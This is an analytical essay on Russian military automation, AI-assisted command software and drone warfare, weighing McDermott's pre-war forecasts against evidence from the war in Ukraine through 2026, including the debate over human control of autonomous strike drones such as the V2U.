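*The Rise of Russia's Military Robots*, published by the International Centre for Defence and Security in Tallinn, deals with the decision to release a weapon, which is separate from the choice of a plan. Allik and colleagues conclude that Russian military thinkers generally expect the "trigger" of a combat robot to stay with a human operator, but add that they are not certain what this means. A person might approve each shot, or might authorise a whole mission that the machine then carries out by itself within set limits.

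The report takes Russian requirements for ground robots from a 2019 article in an army journal. The requirements include control by an operator, but also the ability to complete missions autonomously when the situation is uncertain.

Allik and colleagues think Russia might give machines more "kill authority" than its theorists suggest. One reason they give is that buildings block radio signals, so a robot in a city may lose contact with its operator when it has to act. They also point to Russia's disregard for civilian casualties in recent wars, and to its wish for a pace of operations that soldiers cannot sustain. The argument about radio links is the strongest, because it would apply to any army. It was still speculative as a forecast about Russia in 2021, and they doubted that Russian AI was good enough to field autonomous ground vehicles soon.

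Allik and colleagues are less convincing when they say that ethical concerns do not hold Russian developers back. Russia's opposition to an international ban on autonomous weapons gives this claim some support. But in the CNA study *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia*, Edmonds, Bendett and colleagues (2021) found a prevalent view among Russian military writers that an operator must stay in the decision cycle, partly for ethical reasons. Others expected total autonomy to become unavoidable, partly because of what they believed the United States intended. Some Russian opinion was therefore closer to the Western debate than Allik and colleagues suggest.

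Their report repeats the announcement of the ISBU headquarters software and says the system "slashes" the time a commander needs. Later it says that AI is arguably not yet good enough to give commanders comprehensive support, and that Russia has been simplifying its decision-making so that fairly simple software can help. This later account explains the ISBU better than the word "breakthrough" does, and it fits what McDermott and Bartles say about drills and charts.

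### What is left to the commander

Makarov had promised in 2010 that the commanding officer would keep the final say, and in all of these accounts the officer does. McDermott says that the ISBU makes the officer's choice faster and more accurate. It may also narrow that choice, though this is an inference from his description. The software produces the list of plans and ranks them. A commander can change the ranking criterion, but he has to work out any plan that isn't on the list himself.

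This would be a bigger change for a Russian officer than for an American one. McDermott and Bartles describe a Russian commander who writes his own plan. Given a ranked list, he would instead approve others' proposals, as an American commander does. The American can ask his staff officers why they prefer one plan to another, but McDermott does not say whether the ISBU shows the reasons for its ranking.

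McDermott's sources disagree about how much of the planning the software does. In the 2019 article, it generates the plans. In the 2020 study, automated systems test possible courses of action and suggest improvements. Sozvezdiye's list of tasks for YeSU-TZ also includes forecasting what will happen "depending on various decisions made by the commander". Software of this kind checks an idea that the officer still comes up with himself, and could improve his judgement by showing him a fuel shortage or a likely loss that he had missed.

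The sharpest objection to computer-generated plans comes from a 2012 post by a Russian military blogger, dragon_first_ru, which McDermott and Bartles print in translation as an annex. The blogger thought it "futile and indeed harmful" to have a computer work through the options at tactical level and leave the commander only to choose among them. The post argues that nobody had reliable numbers for surprise, fatigue or unit cohesion, which often decide small battles. It adds that similar programs already existed for higher headquarters, and that in exercises they had produced generic, cautious plans that an enemy could easily predict. The blogger wanted software that would deliver a human commander's orders faster. McDermott and Bartles read the post generously when they introduce it as evidence that the blogger thought an algorithm-based system feasible.

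The post also shows how a ranking can mislead. A battalion has to take a hill, and the computer gives each of four plans up to five points on each criterion and adds them up. The plan with the highest total has a zero for losses, so the battalion would take the hill but then be unfit to fight. With four criteria, a plan that scores five on three of them and zero on losses gets 15 points and beats a plan that scores three on everything, which gets 12. In the blogger's procedure, someone looks at the separate scores and sends the plan back, but a commander who saw only the ranking would miss the problem.

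Whether the commander questions the top-ranked plan depends partly on time. Sozvezdiye gives a figure of up to 60 minutes for making the decision and plotting it on the map, so the software itself does not force him to hurry. The pressure comes from the system's purpose, which is to act before the enemy does. If he uses the time saved to question the plan, he gives up the advantage the system was built to provide. This too is an inference, since McDermott treats speed almost entirely as a benefit.

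Some of the judgement also passes to people the commander may never meet. Someone decides how many points good morale is worth, and someone in a subordinate unit reports that morale is good. A junior officer who wants to please his superiors can distort the calculation before the commander sees any plan. McDermott quotes Murakhovsky's remark that accuracy depends on the source data and the algorithms, which covers both problems, but does not follow it up. His article on the ISBU also does not say whether any commander at Tsentr 2019 rejected the plan the software ranked first.

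## The war in Ukraine as a test of McDermott's account, 2022 to 2026

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and McDermott published his study of Russian drones on 23 March. His first judgement on the war, given in the study's summary, was that Russia had credible reconnaissance and strike drones in service but its forces "under-used" them in the opening phase, along with the rest of their most advanced equipment. He found this curious and suggested that the General Staff had not thought it would need them.

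Kaushal and Cranny-Evans cite a later paper by McDermott and Bartles, *Defining the "Special Military Operation"*, which the NATO Defense College issued in 2022 and updated on 14 February 2025. In Russian usage, a special military operation has narrow aims and a set timeframe, and ranks below a "local war". Kaushal and Cranny-Evans think the label shaped how Russia planned its first precision strikes. They count roughly 150 cruise missile strikes in the first month. The United States fired 300 Tomahawks in the first three days of the 1991 Gulf War, in a much smaller theatre.

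In the preface to his 2022 book, McDermott wrote that nobody could judge Russia's long modernisation by this war alone. Bartles argued this at greater length in the foreword. Most of the available information came from "Ukrainian-friendly sources". A Russian law of 4 March 2022 set prison terms of up to 15 years for spreading "fake news", which helped to silence the Russian analysts and bloggers on whom specialists normally rely. A video of a supply failure might show a general problem or an isolated one. Outsiders could not yet separate the army's own failings from those of planners who had perhaps expected little resistance. The Russian military would also adapt, so a lesson from one phase might not hold in the next.

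These were good reasons for caution in 2022, but they are weaker now because Russian officers and military journals have since described many of the same failures. Bartles's point about adaptation has held up best.

### Three minutes or three hours

Estimates of how long Russian guns took to fire on a new target vary widely. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) in Washington cites Russian reports of frequent delays of up to four hours in 2022. *Russia Struggling To Integrate Its Most Effective Unmanned System* (Battersby, 2024), an article for the US Army's training command, gives a best case of three minutes.

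| Setting | Time from finding the target to firing | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern Ukraine, 2014–15 | Minutes | Kaushal and Cranny-Evans |
| Full-scale war, with an Orlan-10 drone | As little as 3 minutes | Battersby |
| Full-scale war, without an Orlan-10 | Up to 20 minutes | Battersby, from Ukrainian sources |
| Some engagements in 2022 | Close to 3 hours | Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, from Ukrainian soldiers' memories |
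| Frequent delays in 2022 | Up to 4 hours | CEPA, from Russian sources |

Whether a drone was working with the guns probably explains much of the spread. A battery with an Orlan-10 overhead could match the three to seven minutes that Matveyev had wanted in 2005, but there were too few such batteries. According to CEPA, Russia had too few drones to cover several fronts and replace its losses, and only six ageing surveillance satellites. Analysts were slow to process what these collected, communications broke down, and it was often unclear who was responsible for what. McDermott's word "under-used" only partly describes the problem. Some of the equipment stood idle, but much of it had never existed in the numbers that a war on this scale required.

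Battersby reports that as of May 2023 Russian forces did not use the portable Strelets system widely, because there were too few sets, units had configured them wrongly and operators lacked training. CEPA makes the same point, but both rely on one report by Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), so they are not independent evidence. Their finding still weakens the impression left by the 2021 exercises, where selected units had shown the system working.

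For a while, Russian forces could tolerate slow targeting because they had plenty of ammunition. Ukrainian soldiers told reporters in spring 2022 that the Russians fired back 10 to 20 rounds for every one of theirs, and a journalist described 480 Grad rockets landing on a single position. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans also found that Russian forces fired missiles at the wrong targets. By one account, they fired three Tochka-U ballistic missiles at a reconnaissance platoon.

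The loop was slowest at long range. To strike a Ukrainian air defence system, Russian forces first sent the data to the strategic command in Moscow, which passed it to the military districts to include in a 24-hour strike plan. By then, a mobile launcher can be far away. Because the hierarchy caused the delay, faster computers at each level would have removed only part of it.

This record contradicts McDermott's 2019 claim that Russian automated command had moved beyond anything NATO possessed. His more cautious work fits it much better. In a review of McDermott's book, published on the website of Air University Press, a US Air Force publisher, Lieutenant Colonel J. Alexander Ippoliti reads him as finding Russian command adequate for limited operations such as Syria, but without the depth for a large war. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans reach a similar view by comparing 2022 with the fighting of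 2014 and 2015, when Russian units could fill a small area with reconnaissance. Ippoliti also notes that in the book neither McDermott nor the Russian theorists he quotes discuss the need to win control of the air. Russia never won it in Ukraine, and its bombers could not fly freely over the country looking for targets as they had over Syria.

### Lancets, Rubicon and the guns

In late 2022 Russia's reliance on massed fire began to fail. American-made HIMARS rocket launchers hit Russian ammunition depots, Ukrainian units spread out, and Western guns were more accurate than Russian ones and sometimes outranged them. Russia had a laser-guided shell, the Krasnopol, but its range was 25 km, and Russian guns could no longer safely get that close to their targets.

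The Lancet, a loitering munition, filled much of this gap. It is a small drone that can circle over an area before diving on a target. A longer-range drone such as the Z-16 finds a Ukrainian gun, keeps watch and relays the Lancet's signal until the Lancet arrives. The Z-16's operator then observes the hit and orders another strike if the gun survives. This completes the whole reconnaissance-fire loop with far fewer handovers, because there is no battery to move and no firing data to work out. Early Lancets reached about 40 km, but by the end of 2023 a Ukrainian spokesperson was reporting ranges of 70 to 100 km. LostArmour, a pro-Russian website that tracks Ukrainian losses, recorded 777 Lancet strikes in 2023 and just over 1,800 in 2024, some 1,300 of them against artillery.

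Russian forces continued to use artillery alongside Lancets. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans describe a typical procedure from 2024, in which ordinary artillery first shelled the position to pin down the Ukrainian crews. Lancets followed one after another until one hit. If they all failed, an Orlan-30 drone might mark the target with a laser for a Krasnopol shell. That summer Russian guns fired about 45,000 rounds a day, some of them North Korean.

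Kaushal and Cranny-Evans also tested whether Lancets reduced the need for shelling. In three sectors, weeks with more Lancet strikes tended to have fewer shelling events (correlations of about −0.3 over some 130 weeks), but this may only mean that units turned to Lancets when shells ran short. They then checked whether shelling fell after Lancet strikes rose. The estimates suggested that it did, but were too uncertain to rule out no effect. The fighting itself is stronger evidence than these estimates for their broader conclusion that precision strike complements massed artillery.

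The most specialised Russian drone unit is the Rubicon Centre, which the military set up to develop new tactics outside established doctrine. On the front line, Rubicon mainly attacks what the Ukrainians use to see and communicate: drones and their crews, small radars, jammers, radio equipment and supply routes, at up to 40 km. It finds hidden crews partly by detecting signals from their antennas. Pushing the jammers back lets its own drones reach the next crews more easily. Radio Free Europe reported that Rubicon had destroyed 70 per cent of the drone units in one Ukrainian brigade. This is close to the contest for command-and-control superiority that McDermott described in 2018, an idea theorists had years before the army had a unit that could carry it out.

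In summer 2025 the 2nd Combined Arms Army, which held 32 km of front, tried to organise its strike drones by depth. FPRI's *Russia’s Drone Line Experiment* (2026), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute in Philadelphia, gives the plan:

| Distance beyond the Ukrainian front line | Main task | Who did it |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 km | "Total clearance" | 165 people in 10 sectors |
| 5–10 km | Attacking supply routes | 293 people in 8 sectors, mostly from special forces, reconnaissance and artillery |
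| Beyond 10 km | Deeper targets | Rubicon detachments |

The plan allotted 560 drones a day. The larger Centre grouping of forces then adopted the system, and by autumn it had about 1,700 drone crews.

Kaushal and Cranny-Evans conclude that the war has blurred the line between the reconnaissance-fire and reconnaissance-strike complexes, mainly because units now use weapons once meant for valuable targets to hit individual guns and wear the enemy down. The Drone Line also points to a change in command. Pre-war theory left the first 40 km to brigades and divisions, but in this case an army, and later a whole grouping, was assigning drones to targets within 10 km. Control of longer-range weapons may have moved down to a lower level, as CEPA thinks Russia may have attached Iskander missile battalions to armies' artillery brigades. It is therefore much harder than it used to be to tell from a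 target's depth who controls a strike.

None of this has won the war. FPRI found that Russia narrowed Ukraine's lead in drones during 2025, but that concentrating elite drone units in the Centre grouping's area brought no breakthrough that autumn. One reason, according to Jack Watling, quoted in RUSI's *Is the Russian Military Adapting Effectively to the Drone Age?* (2026), is that outside drone attacks, Russian forces struggle with complicated manoeuvres involving different types of troops, because the soldiers lack the training to understand their orders. Reports from 2026 differ on who is ahead in drones. In May a Ukrainian corps near Pokrovsk said the Russians had the advantage in its sector, according to Meduza's *Panic in the rear* (2026), while the Kyiv Independent wrote at about the same time that Ukrainian drone programmes had begun to outperform Russia's at every level. Both could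 be true, since the corps was describing only its own sector.

McDermott was broadly right that Russia would move towards precision weapons, constant reconnaissance and shorter loops between reconnaissance and strike, and it kept doing so after a bad start to the war. The evidence gives less support to his explanation of what drives the change. In 2022 he called Russia's drone programmes a "national self-correction" that did not stem mainly from competition with foreign armies. But the Drone Line took its name from a Ukrainian scheme, and FPRI describes a regular pattern in which Ukraine innovates first and Russia copies the result, then often scales it up more effectively.

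He also wrongly expected reconnaissance to remain the drones' main role. Colonel Sergey Ishtuganov, deputy head of Russia's Unmanned Systems Forces, says drones now carry out up to 80 per cent of all fire missions. Ishtuganov has an obvious interest in a high figure, but the Centre grouping alone limited itself to 4,000 first-person-view drones a day, which pilots steer into their targets through an onboard camera. The large armed drones that featured at Zapad 2021 mattered much less. Russia had only a handful of Orions (the aircraft McDermott calls the Inokhodets) in February 2022, and Ukrainian air defences shot down at least six. McDermott's reasoning was better than his forecast, since he had argued that Russia's difficulty was finding targets, and a small strike drone is useful largely because it carries its own camera.

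### Many small programs

McDermott and Bartles expected Russia to integrate its automated command systems adequately between 2025 and 2030. In *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Kateryna Bondar reports that the defence ministry has instead put less effort into one comprehensive system and more into programs that each do a particular job at the front.

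The unified tactical system that McDermott calls YeSU-TZ reportedly went into production by 2018. In combat it suffered from unreliable data links, uneven integration between units and poor resistance to jamming. The public doubts about it that McDermott and Bartles reported in 2020 were well founded. CSIS blames institutions more than technology. State institutes set up to design missiles developed software slowly and still gathered users' requirements largely through paper questionnaires.

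In the meantime, soldiers improvised with civilian apps. They marked targets in AlpineQuest, a hiking app, until a version containing spyware circulated in early 2025 and leaked their locations. They streamed drone video over Discord, a chat service for gamers, and many kept using it after Russia banned it in 2024.

Glaz/Groza, which appeared in 2023, is a more secure replacement. Its developer is unknown, like those of many tools that began with civilian volunteers.

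1. The drone operator puts a crosshair on the target and clicks. Glaz ("eye"), an app on the drone's controller, works out the coordinates.
2. The target appears on a colleague's tablet running Groza ("thunderstorm"), which calculates how to aim the gun.
3. A fire direction officer receives the complete firing data and sends it to the crew.
4. After the first round lands, the operator moves the crosshair to the point of impact. Groza calculates the correction.

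CSIS says this cut the time from detection to impact from hours to a few minutes. The best batteries were already that fast in 2022, so the gain was in making that speed common. By August 2025, drone units, artillery batteries and fire control crews were reportedly using the software routinely, and a military academy was teaching it. The software replaces the spoken relay that Grau and Bartles had observed before the war.

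The ministry is still pursuing larger systems. In August 2025 it announced Svod, a tactical system meant to give units a common view of the battlefield, with field trials due that autumn. But early that year Russian military scholars had admitted that the forces still lacked a full system for managing drones, and estimated that they were one and a half to two years behind Ukraine. The prototypes mostly treated drones as remote sensors. Agamalyan's 2017 complaint that command systems left out drones was still largely true.

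Communications remain a weak point too. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* reports that Russia has been building mesh networks, in which drones or ground stations relay signals to one another. Russia has also been looking for alternatives to Starlink, the American satellite service, to recreate the effects of its January 2026 strikes on Ukrainian supply lines. Relying on a foreign company's satellites falls short of the self-sufficient network that Russian planners wanted.

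McDermott's account of speed needs to be assessed separately for firing and for command decisions. Russian forces can now often fire within minutes of finding a target, as the theorists had promised, but there is much less evidence that their headquarters decide faster. CSIS cites a Russian analysis in which commanders and staffs spent over 55 per cent of their planning time drafting, presenting and approving documents. Russian specialists rate their country's text-processing AI as still at the research stage, and describe software that forecasts losses and rates of advance as part of a future command system. It is therefore hard to see how the ISBU could have delivered a breakthrough in this work in 2019.

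### The drone without a radio

Russian doctrine uses AI in command to interpret sensor data and to give commanders forecasts and recommendations. Formal authority and responsibility stay with the commander. Makarov took this position in 2010, and Glaz/Groza fits it, at least on paper, because a person marks the target and an officer sends the firing data. But the officer receives a finished calculation for a target that someone else has chosen, and has only minutes to question it.

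Jamming makes the official position harder to maintain than planning software does, because it can cut the link between an operator and a drone that is about to strike. Some Russian drones avoid this by trailing a fibre-optic cable, which keeps the pilot in control but adds weight and limits range. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar 2026) describes another approach, used in the Molniya, a cheap drone made of foam and plywood. The operator locks on to a target, and if the signal fails, the drone's software follows the target and completes the attack. A person has still chosen what to hit, but nobody can call off the attack after the link is lost. The Lancet also has software that can refine its final approach, though Ukrainian specialists who watched footage of one much-publicised Lancet strike on a naval drone thought that a human had steered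 it throughout.

The V2U, a small attack drone with a range of 40 to 60 km and a warhead of up to 3 kg, goes further toward autonomy. Ukrainian technicians who examined V2Us recovered in June and July 2025 found mobile network modems that an operator could have used to communicate with them. They found no modem or other means of outside communication in those recovered in October and November. The drones carried an Nvidia computer able to run image-recognition software and a laser altimeter that helped them fly low without satellite navigation. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous weapon.

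The missing modem is the strongest part of this evidence. If the technicians are right, nobody could have steered those drones in flight, approved their targets or called them back. But the finding comes from one side in the war, and Bondar does not say how many drones the technicians examined.

It is less certain that the V2U chooses its own targets. A drone without a radio might just fly to coordinates entered before launch. The evidence for target selection is the onboard computer, the recognition software it reportedly runs and the drones' behaviour in the air. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked. But drones recovered in June and July still had modems, so an operator may have been involved. Bondar also suggests, explicitly as an inference, that V2Us recognise one another by markings painted on their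 wings and coordinate as a swarm.

The combined evidence makes it probable that Russia has used a weapon that selects targets without a person approving each one, but it does not show that this is common. The Centre grouping's 1,700 drone crews are a better guide to ordinary practice in 2025, and most first-person-view drones still have a pilot who sees the target and decides to hit it.

The V2U does not strictly contradict the official position either. Somebody decides to launch it, presumably towards an area where Ukrainian forces are likely to be, and a Russian commander could say that this was the decision he is responsible for. In 2021, Allik and colleagues had raised both this reading of the human "trigger" and the pressure from lost radio links. McDermott's work does not prepare a reader for either, because he described how fast information would reach the officer who decides and assumed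 that this officer would still have a link to the weapon.
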